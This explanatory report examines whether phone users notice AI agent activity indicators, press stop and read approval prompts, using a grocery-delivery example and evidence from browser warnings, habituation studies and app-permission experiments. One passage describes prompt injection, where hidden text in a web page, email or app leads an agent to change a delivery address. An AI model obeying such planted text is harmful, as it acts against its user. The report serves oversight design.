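# Do People Notice Phone-Agent Indicators and Press Stop? The Evidence from Warnings, Consent Requests and Agent Oversight

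## What a phone agent asks its user to notice and do

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a smartphone by reading the screen and operating apps for its user. Google's assistant Gemini does this on recent Pixel phones and some Samsung ones, tapping and scrolling through an app's ordinary screens after the user types or speaks a request. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had it compare Uber fares to an airport, add a few groceries to an order and repeat an old coffee order. Such an agent can also buy the wrong thing or send it to the wrong house, so phone agents usually come with controls that let the user see the agent working, stop it and approve some of its steps. The controls protect only a user who notices them, understands them and acts in time. No single study measures that whole sequence on a phone, so most of the evidence comes from related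 cases such as browser warnings, cookie banners and coding agents.

A user might ask a phone agent to repeat last week's grocery order, then open a messaging app and start answering a friend. The supermarket account holds two addresses, the user's own and their mother's, and the last delivery went to the mother. The agent fills the basket correctly but leaves the mother's address selected. For a minute or two, the user could still correct the address.

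### Three controls on one grocery order

A phone agent can work out of sight while the user reads messages. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini operates the app inside a virtual phone environment on the device and continues even if the user closes the chat. An activity indicator, which shows that an agent or sensor is active, remains on the screen. Gemini's indicator is a notification chip at the top of the screen that the user cannot dismiss, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. In May 2026 Google also previewed Android Halo, a "subtle" status sign in the same part of the screen, meant to show an agent's progress without interrupting the user. In August, Android Authority likened it to the existing camera and microphone indicators.

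An activity indicator helps only if the user looks at it and knows what it means. Even then, the chip shows only that Gemini is running. To check the address, the user must open the progress view and watch.

The stop control is the button or gesture that halts a running agent. 9to5Google describes one route to it: the user sees a "Working on this task" message and taps "View progress", which opens a shrunken view of the app with a running description of the current step and two buttons, "Stop task" and "Take control". Stopping takes two taps from the chat, and the live notification has its own "Stop task" button, which is quicker. Pressing the button is easy, but it doesn't alert the user to a problem, so the user has the harder job of noticing that something is wrong while stopping still helps. For example, "Stop task" can keep the agent from checking out a basket of groceries, but it doesn't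 cancel the delivery once the supermarket has the order.

An approval prompt, by contrast, is a dialog that makes the agent wait until the user allows or refuses a proposed action. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before actions such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, and that it may hand the phone back for passwords, payment details and the final step of a transaction. In Singh's trial, the agent returned at the end and left the checkout page and the payment to him. The user must read what is on the screen and compare it with what they wanted.

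Approval prompts also have gaps. Google's wording covers *changing* an address, but in the grocery case the wrong address was already selected, so the agent changes nothing. Read literally, the wording requires no prompt before checkout, where the address may be one line among prices and delivery slots. The user gives the agent permission to run separately and in advance, without approving the address for any later order. Singh had to grant this permission app by app, and Google's help page lists a general setting with the choices "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow".

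The controls also differ in what happens when the user ignores them. If the user doesn't look at the activity indicator, the agent carries on. If the user doesn't answer an approval prompt, the agent waits, and a delayed dinner order is annoying but harmless. The danger with a prompt is that the user will answer it without reading it.

Google tells users on the same help page that "monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk", and makes them responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. But people give an agent an errand so that they can do something else. Singh did watch the small window throughout, but attributed this to novelty.

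### The unexpected agent and the erring agent

Whether an activity indicator is useful depends on what the user already knows. Much of the evidence on small indicators applies to only one of the two situations this creates.

In one case, which this report calls the unexpected agent, an agent is running that the user did not start or has forgotten. Google says Gemini starts automating an app only when the user tells it to, which would make an uninvited agent rare on that feature. Unexpected agents could arise more easily with other features. Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, describes a proactive part of Gemini that learns the user's routines and performs some tasks by itself, such as sending a weekly recap to a manager. He also describes Anthropic's agent Claude Duet, which runs on a remote virtual machine and keeps working after the user has switched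 the phone off.

Forgetting is probably the more common route. One example in Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* is an instruction to go through unread email at seven every morning and archive anything unimportant. A user who set that up in March may have forgotten it by October, when the agent archives a letter from the bank. Google advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, and warns that users may not be able to stop a scheduled action that runs while they are offline. In that case, a good indicator and a good stop button would not help.

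When an agent runs unexpectedly while the user is holding the phone, though, the indicator shows that something is running when the user believed nothing was. The user doesn't need to know anything about addresses or baskets to find that odd and look into it.

The grocery order is the other situation, in which the user starts the agent and it then makes a mistake. The chip has been on since the user made the request, and it looks the same whether the address is right or wrong, so seeing it gives the user no evidence either way. A user could notice the chip every time and still send the food to the wrong house. At best, it reminds the user to check the order.

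Malicious instructions can also cause an agent's errors. Google's help page describes prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page, an email or an app misleads the agent, and lists a changed delivery address as one possible result. The indicator is no more informative in this case, because the user still started the agent and expects to see it running.

We can therefore learn about the unexpected agent from findings on whether people spot a small coloured dot, but almost nothing about the erring one. The relevant evidence for the erring agent concerns people who watch an agent's steps or read its prompts.

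### From signal to action

Research on warnings commonly uses Michael Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model (C-HIP) to break down the steps between a signal and a response. A source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who may be distracted by other stimuli. The receiver's attention must switch to the warning and stay there. The next stages are comprehension and memory, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation, after which the receiver may or may not act. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) used the model to examine browser warnings about phishing, the practice of imitating trusted websites to collect personal information.

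Egelman and colleagues turn the stages into questions that a researcher can ask about any indicator. For a phone agent, these questions reduce to five steps.

| Step | Questions in Egelman and colleagues | How the grocery order can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is in view | How does it interact with other indicators and stimuli? | The phone is in a pocket, or the address sits below the visible part of the checkout page |
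| The user notices it | Do users notice the indicator? | The user's eyes are on the friend's message |
| The user understands it | Do users know what it means, and what they should do? | The user takes the chip for a download, or does not know that it leads to a stop button |
| The user judges that it matters | Do users believe it, and are they motivated to act? | The agent got the last ten orders right, and the conversation is more interesting |
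| The user acts in time | Will users actually perform the action? | The user opens the progress view after the order has gone through |

Failure at any one step defeats the control, however well the others go. The arithmetic is worth doing once. Let each step have a probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability that the signal leads to a timely action is then the product:

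P(action) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If, for illustration, 80 percent of the users who reached each of the five steps completed it, about 33 percent (0.8⁵) would complete all five. The overall rate can't exceed the lowest rate at any step. If one user in ten notices the chip, even a flawless stop button behind it can help at most one user in ten, so making the chip easier to notice matters more than improving the button. A study of a single step can therefore set an upper limit on how well a control works, but it can't show that the control works.

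The product describes only what one control contributes, and a user may also avoid harm by luck. Someone who never sees the chip may still catch the address in a confirmation email, and someone who refuses every prompt out of irritation will also refuse the bad one.

None of the questions in the middle column covers how quickly the user must respond. A browser warning that blocks a page stays there until the user responds, but a phone agent keeps tapping. After the agent makes an error, the user must notice, decide and press stop before it takes a step that nobody can undo. An approval prompt removes this time limit for the action it covers because the agent waits for the user's answer, which is a great advantage over a stop control.

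Egelman and colleagues also distinguish passive indicators from interrupting warnings, a distinction that recurs throughout the literature. A passive indicator signals a possible danger through colour, text or other means without stopping the user's task. An interrupting warning blocks the task until the user responds. (They call this an "active" warning, which could be confusing here because the agent is active too.) The chip is a passive indicator, while an approval prompt that covers the screen is an interrupting warning.

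On a phone, an approval prompt can also pause the agent without interrupting the user. In *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*, Sharma (2026) reports that Sameer Samat, the head of Android, described one spot in the status bar where agents will both update the user and get input. A question about the delivery address would then appear in the same place as a progress report that needs no answer, and the user would have to notice the question there before answering it.

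### Habituation, inattentional blindness and consent fatigue

Three kinds of lapse can break the sequence, and people often lump them together as "users ignore warnings".

Inattentional blindness is failing to see something in plain view because attention is on another task. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, raise it as a risk for the coloured dots that Android shows when an app uses the camera or microphone, because a person absorbed in a task may miss a new and unexpected stimulus. It can happen even the first time an indicator appears, to a user who would recognise it at once if asked to look.

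Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, so it develops only after earlier exposure. A user who saw the chip clearly in the first week, when nothing came of it, may barely notice it by the tenth. A chip that appears with every errand, and nearly always during errands that go well, seems close to ideal for producing habituation.

Consent fatigue is agreeing to requests without weighing them because there have been so many. The user notices the prompt, and may even read it, but presses "Allow" without considering whether to agree. Guerra and colleagues expect people to tire of permission systems that keep interrupting them, often without their knowing what difference their answer would make.

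In principle, one could tell the lapses apart by changing one thing at a time. If the messaging app is removed, a user with inattentional blindness sees the chip. If the chip is redrawn, a habituated user should respond to it again, at least for a while. Neither change has much effect on a user with consent fatigue, who already saw the prompts and has had too many of them. A log of button presses may not distinguish habituated users from fatigued ones, because both press "Allow" quickly.

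Each problem needs a different remedy. To counter inattentional blindness, the designer has to put the signal where the user is looking, interrupt the user, or wait until the user has finished typing. Showing the chip less often would not help with inattentional blindness, but it would reduce habituation. Changing the chip's appearance when the agent moves from filling a basket to choosing where to deliver it would also reduce habituation. To reduce consent fatigue, the designer should ask the user to decide only on the actions that matter, and include the deciding fact (here, the mother's address) in the question itself.

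Suppose a household places three orders a week, one order in 100 has a serious error, and the agent asks six questions per order. The user then sees 936 prompts a year, of which one or two concern a real mistake, or roughly one in 600. Asking only once per order, at checkout, raises the share to one in 100. These figures are made up, but any agent that is usually right will mostly ask its user to approve correct actions, and a smaller share of its prompts will need refusing as it improves.

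The remedies also conflict with each other. Interrupting the user is the surest way to overcome inattentional blindness, but every needless interruption adds to habituation and consent fatigue. Guerra and colleagues present Android's dots as a possible compromise that informs users promptly without annoying them, but people may miss the dots because they are so unobtrusive.

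## Browser warnings: how often people click through

Among prompts similar to an approval prompt, the best measured is the full-page warning that a browser shows in place of a suspicious website. The user must go back or continue before anything else can happen, and browser makers have recorded tens of millions of these choices. People heeded some of these warnings nine times in ten and others less than a third of the time.

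### Paper clips and fake emails

Egelman and colleagues recruited people around Pittsburgh for what they described as a study of online shopping. Each participant used their own credit card to buy a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email that imitated one of the shops, then told the participant to check that the order had gone through. The link in the email led to a fake login page, where the browser showed its warning, if it had one. Participants did not know the study was about security, so they saw the warning in roughly the state of mind of someone trying to get an order shipped.

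Sixty people received at least one of the emails. Their group depended on the browser they already used.

| What the browser showed | Participants | Entered personal information on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting warning, Firefox 2.0 | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Interrupting warning, Internet Explorer 7 | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Passive warning, Internet Explorer 7 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| No warning | 10 | 9 (90%) |

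The passive warning gave no measurable protection. It was a small box that could take up to five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten participants missed it this way, two of them on both fake sites. Eight saw it at some point, but only one left the site. The box described a problem without recommending an action, and people who read it did not know what to do, while some trusted the shop.

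Interrupting people was not enough either, as Internet Explorer's 45 percent shows. Half of that group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired certificates, a much less serious problem, and its users had learned to dismiss it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. Two others closed the warning four or five times without reading it and decided that the website was broken. They came to no harm, because closing the page was the safe thing to do.

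The groups were small, and people's choice of browser determined which group they were in. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 percent. The difference between the passive and the interrupting warnings is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Twenty-five million warnings

Many security specialists long thought warning users was nearly pointless. Edward Felten and Gary McGraw wrote that users would choose dancing pigs over security every time, and laboratory studies seemed to support this view. In two of them, between 55 and 80 percent of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning. But in one of the two, more than 40 percent of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

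Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. They used telemetry, the usage statistics that a browser sends to its maker if the user has agreed. Chrome and Firefox recorded each time a user saw a warning, clicked through it or left. A clickthrough counted only if the user completed every step needed to reach the page, and Akhawe and Felt excluded warnings that users could not bypass. The clickthrough rate is the number of clickthroughs divided by the number of warnings shown, so a person who clicks through the same warning nine times counts nine times.

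They collected data on 25,405,944 phishing, malware and SSL warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. Malware warnings are about sites that may infect the computer. SSL warnings are about the encrypted connection to a site (SSL is the older name for the technology behind HTTPS). The browser shows an SSL warning when it checks the site's certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity, and the check fails.

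| Warning | Firefox: shown | Firefox: clickthrough rate | Chrome: shown | Chrome: clickthrough rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2,163,866 | 7.2% | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 100,004 | 9.1% | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| SSL | 10,976 | 33.0% | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most warnings turned people back. This overturned the general claim that users ignore warnings, since these people were doing their own browsing with no researcher watching. The evidence is weakest for Firefox's SSL warning, because a measurement problem forced Akhawe and Felt to rely on a small sample of people testing pre-release versions. All the users in the study had volunteered to share statistics, and Akhawe and Felt suspected such people might click through more readily than others.

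However, the sixth case, Chrome's SSL warnings, made up two thirds of all the warnings shown. Multiplying the clickthrough rates by the counts gives roughly 13 million clickthroughs, so people bypassed about half of the warnings they saw, even though they heeded most kinds of warning.

Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. If early users of phone agents are similarly confident, their behaviour may look worse than the general public's.

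### What a clickthrough does not prove

Clicking through an SSL warning isn't always a mistake, so 70.2 percent can't be read as the share of people who weren't paying attention. An attacker on the network can cause the warning, but so can a badly configured server or a certificate the site's owner forgot to renew, and the browser usually can't tell which. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites set off false warnings. Clickthrough would be a fairly reasonable measure of inattention for malware and phishing warnings, because the list of dangerous sites behind them was almost always right and the ideal rate was close to zero.

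A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *f* be the share of warnings that are false alarms, and let *c* stand for the clickthrough rate on each kind:

overall rate = f × c(false) + (1 − f) × c(real)

Suppose that one SSL warning in 20 came from a real attack, so that *f* is 0.95. Chrome's overall clickthrough rate of 70.2 percent could then mean that users turned back from every attack and clicked through 74 percent of the false alarms. It could also mean that they clicked through every attack and 69 percent of the false alarms. We therefore can't infer the catch rate, the share of real dangers that people stop, from the adherence rate alone, which is the share of warnings that they heed. The same problem affects any count of how often users approve an agent's actions.

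Akhawe and Felt had to infer attention from behaviour, and they found signs of both care and haste. Chrome users bypassed 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate, which suggests that at least some people read the warnings. About a fifth of the time, Firefox users who reached the last step before a flagged site unticked a box that would have made the exception permanent. But 47 percent of the Chrome users who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47 percent of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked fastest through the most common error, which fits warning fatigue but could also mean that they correctly recognised a familiar false alarm.

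*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) later surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Their reasons for heeding or bypassing the warnings were varied and depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) examined whether users' browsing history and the site's reputation helped explain why Chrome users bypassed about a fifth of malware warnings. Someone who has visited a site for years has some evidence of their own to weigh against the warning, although it is poor evidence about whether the site was recently compromised.

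### Why Chrome's rate was twice Firefox's

The 37-point gap between the two SSL warnings was useful because some of its causes had to be under the designers' control. Akhawe and Felt considered that Firefox required three clicks to continue while Chrome required one, and that Firefox showed a picture of a policeman. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded and could account for up to 15 points of the gap. The two browsers might also attract different people.

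Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of warning design in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*. They randomly assigned Chrome 29 users to one of seven warnings, including a close copy of Firefox's, and recorded 130,754 showings over ten days. The copy cut Chrome's clickthrough rate from 67.9 to 56.1 percent. After allowing for a final pop-up that Firefox had and the copy lacked, they attributed between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' rates to design.

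The researchers had less success identifying which part of the design lowered the click-through rate. Adding a policeman to Chrome's own warning left the rate at 68.9 percent, and adding a drawing of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5 percent. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning made no difference. An extra click deterred few people, since 98 percent of those who took the first step past the warning also took the second. Firefox's pop-up, which gave more technical information, turned back about 15 percent of the people who reached it. It seems that people decide once, and that a further click changes little unless it comes with new information.

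Much of the remaining gap probably came from how long each browser stored a user's decision. By default, Firefox kept an exception permanently, whereas Chrome soon showed the warning again. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records a clickthrough rate of 50 percent. Chrome shows a warning on every visit, so it shows ten and records 90 percent for the same behavior.

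*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) used 1,614,542 warnings to test how long Chrome should store a user's decision to bypass a warning. Users heeded 56 percent of warnings when Chrome deleted the decision at browser restart, and 75 percent when it kept the decision for three months. But the longer period also increased what Weinberger and Felt called regret, which they measured by how often people who had once bypassed a warning turned back when it reappeared. This happened 16 percent of the time under the short policy and 26 percent under the long one. Some of those people had presumably been visiting a site they would have avoided if Chrome had shown the warning again sooner. Google chose one week, and ordinary users then heeded about 72 percent of warnings.

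Weinberger and Felt hoped that people would take warnings more seriously if they saw fewer false alarms. Brain-imaging work on repeated warnings makes this plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. Removing repeat warnings that people would have dismissed anyway automatically raises the adherence rate, as in the example of the two sites, even if nobody pays more attention. The clearest gain was that users had fewer pointless questions to answer.

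### A blue button

The largest improvement came from a redesign by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), described in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They wanted a warning that people would understand or, failing that, one that would steer them to safety. They removed technical terms, shortened the text and gave examples of what an attacker might steal. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the option to proceed behind a plain link marked "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, meaning that the page's appearance promotes one choice.

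An experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome separated the text from the appearance.

| Text | Appearance | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the new appearance raised it by another 26. Google adopted the grey version, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37 to 62 percent. Several months later it was still 61 percent, so novelty can't explain much of the rise. Each of these three figures is based on more than 20 million warnings. Most users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, so they had little chance to get used to the new page.

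The redesign moved millions of decisions a month in the safe direction, but it didn't give most people a correct idea of the danger. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49.2 percent chose the right one (a hacker might read the email), up from 37.7 percent with Chrome's old text but about the same as if they had guessed at random.

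That is a good result if leaving is nearly always the better choice. It also means the extra adherence came from people following the page's recommendation, so it would have done little good if the recommendation had been wrong.

### Fewer warnings, and a label that became a question

Chrome has long marked pages without HTTPS as "Not Secure" in the address bar, a passive indicator. In October 2025, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting with version 154 a year later. Users could already turn this setting on, but version 154 would make it the default.

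The change was possible only because insecure pages had become rare. HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020. Even so, asking before every insecure visit would have produced a warning on about one page visit in 50. Google therefore excluded private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where certificates are hard to get and the risk is lower. It also stopped Chrome from asking again about insecure sites the user visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

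Google completed the change in October 2026. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, give three reasons why the label was not enough. People can miss it. Chrome can't show it when an insecure address immediately redirects to another page. Most importantly, in their view, it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. Warnings were less frequent than in the trial, according to early figures quoted by Pogorelec (2026) in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*. Nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw none in a given week and under 1 percent saw three or more. Warnings were even rarer on phones. Once a user has allowed a site, Chrome doesn't ask again unless two weeks pass without a visit. These figures don't measure how often people heed the warning.

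Chrome still shows certificate warnings alongside the new question, and they have not changed, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*. They may soon become more common for a while. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March 2027 the browser will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a certain older type of cryptographic key. A customer who sees the warning at a familiar shop that has not replaced its certificate will probably take it for a false alarm, and will usually be right that nobody is attacking them at that moment.

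### From browser warnings to approval prompts

An approval prompt that covers the screen interrupts the user, and interruption was the main difference between warnings that worked and those that failed in the phishing study. The browser figures are of little use for estimating how many people would notice a question in the status bar, where Google plans to put such questions with Android Halo.

The rarity of browser warnings is harder to reproduce in a phone agent. The imaginary grocery household would answer 18 prompts a week, while the median Chrome user in Google's trial saw fewer than one warning. Even one question per order, or three a week, would put the household among the most heavily interrupted 1 percent of desktop Chrome users. An agent could store earlier answers, as Chrome does, and stop asking about an address that the user has approved many times. But the user might have approved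 the mother's address in the past, and the agent would then let the wrong delivery through without asking.

The evidence favours putting the deciding fact in the main text of a warning. Chrome named the certificate error in the body of its SSL warning, and clickthrough rates differed by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox listed the errors in its final pop-up, where people confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the error was. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, so they would probably seldom open a "Details" link to check the delivery address in a phone agent's prompt. Still, clearer wording alone brought almost no improvement in the redesign, so a well-written prompt does not guarantee that people will think before they answer.

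The blue button is the part of Chrome's warning design that suits approval prompts least. A browser can recommend leaving because it warns only when something looks wrong, and the user usually loses only one web page by leaving. An agent that asks before every checkout is nearly always about to do what the user wanted, and a user who refuses doesn't get their groceries. Its designer has no general reason to promote "Refuse", and a bright "Allow" button could steer people towards approving the wrong address as effectively as Chrome's button steered them away from risky sites. Opinionated design makes more sense for the few prompts where the agent has detected something suspicious, such as an address that differs from the one in the user's request.

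None of the high adherence rates applies to an activity indicator. Telemetry can record a click on a full-page warning, but not a failure to look at an icon. The studies of passive browser indicators that Akhawe and Felt review are small and discouraging. In one, eye tracking showed that none of 16 people looked at the lock icon, or at any other sign of a secure connection, while browsing normally. In another, none of 28 people clicked on the sign that a site's owner had passed extra identity checks. The third complaint about the "Not Secure" label, that it comes too late, also applies to an agent's chip if the user notices it only after the order has gone through.

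## Brain and eye-movement studies of repeated warnings

Browser telemetry records what people click, but not whether they looked at the warning first. In a series of studies published from 2015, researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah tried to measure this by showing people the same warnings many times in a brain scanner. They also ran a three-week experiment on people's own Android phones. The phone experiment is better evidence of how users might treat a phone agent's prompts, because it recorded what people chose.

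### How a scanner and an eye tracker measure habituation

When a person sees the same picture again, parts of the brain respond less strongly than they did the first time. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and treat it as a sign of habituation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures it indirectly, by recording how brain activity changes the oxygen level of the blood in cubes of tissue about three millimetres across. Researchers then compare the response to an image the first time it appears with the responses to later appearances.

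People also get tired in a scanner, which could weaken their responses to everything. The Brigham Young researchers therefore mixed in images that participants had never seen. If a new image still produces a strong response late in the session, tiredness can't explain the weak response to a repeated one.

An eye tracker provides a second measure. The eyes jump from spot to spot, resting on each for a fraction of a second, and each rest is called a fixation. People make fewer fixations on an image they have seen before, usually without realising it, as Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

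Researchers still disagree about what causes repetition suppression. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes two explanations, both with some support. Neurons that have just fired may respond less for a while, or the brain may predict what is coming and respond less to what it expected.

### From the second showing to the fifth day

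Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, studied 25 people in a scanner and tracked the mouse movements of another 80, who used their own computers. The two papers describe such similar experiments that it is safer not to count them as independent evidence.

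Testing whether attention comes back overnight requires sessions on more than one day. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Forty warnings appeared four times a day, 20 of them unchanged and 20 with a different look each time. The other images were screenshots of ordinary software. Participants rated the severity of each warning by pressing a button.

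The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19 percent. The total time people's eyes rested on a warning fell less, from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds. So on the fifth day people still spent about two thirds of the available time looking at the warnings, though they had seen some of them nearly 20 times. The researchers called the drop in attention "dramatic", which seems too strong for these figures. But the participants were told to rate the warnings and had nothing else to look at, whereas a phone user with a friend's message to answer has much less reason to keep looking.

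Attention recovered a little overnight. People made an average of 0.37 more fixations on a warning's first showing of the day than on its last showing the day before. This was too little to offset the effect of continued exposure, and by the fifth day brain scans showed no significant recovery. The eye-tracking data suggested that each night's recovery was smaller than the last, but the brain data did not confirm this.

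Longer gaps between warnings might restore more attention, but Vance and colleagues tested only gaps of a day. Most users saw Chrome's redesigned certificate warning once a month or less, and it kept its effect for months, which is consistent with longer gaps helping.

### Warnings that change their appearance

The 20 changing warnings were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance varied between showings while the message stayed the same. The idea comes from a theory of habituation in which the brain stores a model of each stimulus and compares new stimuli with it. In this theory, attention falls when a new stimulus matches the stored model and partly recovers when it doesn't.

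Anderson and colleagues had tried 12 variations in the scanner and kept the four that held attention best. These added a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turned the background red, made the warning jiggle as it appeared, or made it zoom towards the viewer.

Over the five days, these four variations slowed habituation but did not stop it. Within a day, people made about 0.31 fewer fixations each time an unchanging warning was repeated and about 0.20 fewer each time a changing one was, so the decline was roughly a third slower for changing warnings. Across the whole week, it was only about a fifth slower. Changing the warnings did not increase recovery overnight.

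Fifteen people is a small group for measuring a difference of this size. The researchers justified the number with a pilot study in which repetition had such a large effect that four participants would have been enough to detect it. But the benefit of changing the warning is smaller than the effect of repetition, and the statistical evidence for it was modest in most of the brain regions where they reported it.

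### Does less looking mean less heeding?

A person can look at a warning less and still obey it, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 article, which covers the same 15 people. For example, someone who recognises a malware page and closes it at once has barely looked at it but has done what it recommended.

The participants' ratings suggest that they kept taking in what they saw. Vance and colleagues report that participants rated 99.8 percent of the images and, on average, rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary software screens (3.0 against 2.4).

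Repetition suppression isn't specific to warnings either. Kirwan and colleagues showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each. Brain activity fell steadily across the six showings for both kinds of image. Warnings set off stronger responses in some regions, including the anterior insula, which other research links to fear and the anticipation of bad events. But those responses faded at about the same rate as the responses to spreadsheets and word processors. People still use word processors even after their brains have started responding less to the sight of them.

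The same study has some better evidence that people were losing interest. As the warnings were repeated, activity rose in parts of the default mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes more active when people's minds wander. However, the researchers inferred mind-wandering from where the activity occurred and did not ask participants what they were thinking about.

Vance and colleagues (2017) conclude that the root cause of habituation is an obligatory biological response, not "willful carelessness". The brain scans can't support a conclusion that strong. Any change in how someone treats a warning, careless or not, has some counterpart in the brain, so finding one doesn't show that the person had no control over the change. The paper's practical advice, that telling people to try harder will not be enough, is more modest and more convincing.

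Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025), in *When Tuning Out Helps*, propose that habituation can be useful. They study warning labels on short videos and suggest that viewers may stop reading a label but stay alert to the risk it represents. They have only pilot data so far, but the scanner studies could not have ruled this out, because participants in the scanner had nothing to lose and did not have to decide whether to go ahead.

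All the scanner studies come from one overlapping group of researchers. The closest support from elsewhere is behavioural. In a 2013 online experiment reviewed by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. This experiment is closer to the grocery problem than any of the scanner studies, because an agent's checkout prompt will also look the same every time except for an address.

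### Three weeks of app permissions

The field experiment in the 2018 article measured participants' choices. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store that the students opened in their phones' browsers, and told them it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install three apps from a list of ten little-known ones and rank them. Before each installation, the store showed the permissions the app requested.

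Four of the possible permissions were dangerous. They let an app charge purchases to the user's credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time or sell browsing data. Students were told never to install an app that asked for one of these, and warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. They also had to pass a quiz on the list before they began, so any student who later installed a dangerous app had already learned the rule.

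The analysis covers 102 students, who saw a total of 7,248 permission warnings, or nearly five per student each weekday. Of these warnings, 2,695 contained a dangerous permission, and adherence means refusing the app in those cases.

| Warning | Students | Adherence at the start | Adherence after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Polymorphic | 47 | 87% | 76% |

By the end, students who saw the standard warning were installing almost half of the apps they knew they should refuse. Adherence fell by 32 percentage points with the standard warning and by 11 with the polymorphic one, so changing the appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline. The researchers used 16 variations this time, half of them animated with effects like flipping, swinging and pulsing. Each student saw four variations for four days, then switched to another four.

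No single warning did much damage. In the researchers' statistical model, each standard warning that a student had already seen lowered the odds of refusing a dangerous app (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing) by just under 3 percent. The reductions multiply:

odds after *n* warnings ≈ starting odds × e^(−0.027*n*)

The average student saw about 71 warnings. Starting from odds of refusing of about 8 to 1, the formula gives odds of 1.2 to 1 after 71 warnings, or a 54 percent chance of refusing. The researchers observed 55 percent. With polymorphic warnings, the exponent shrinks to −0.012*n*, and the odds fall by 57 percent over 71 warnings instead of 85 percent. The imaginary grocery household, with 18 prompts a week, would reach 71 in about four weeks.

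A break helped here too. Students had about twice the odds of refusing a dangerous permission after a day or more without warnings, although the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a fivefold increase.

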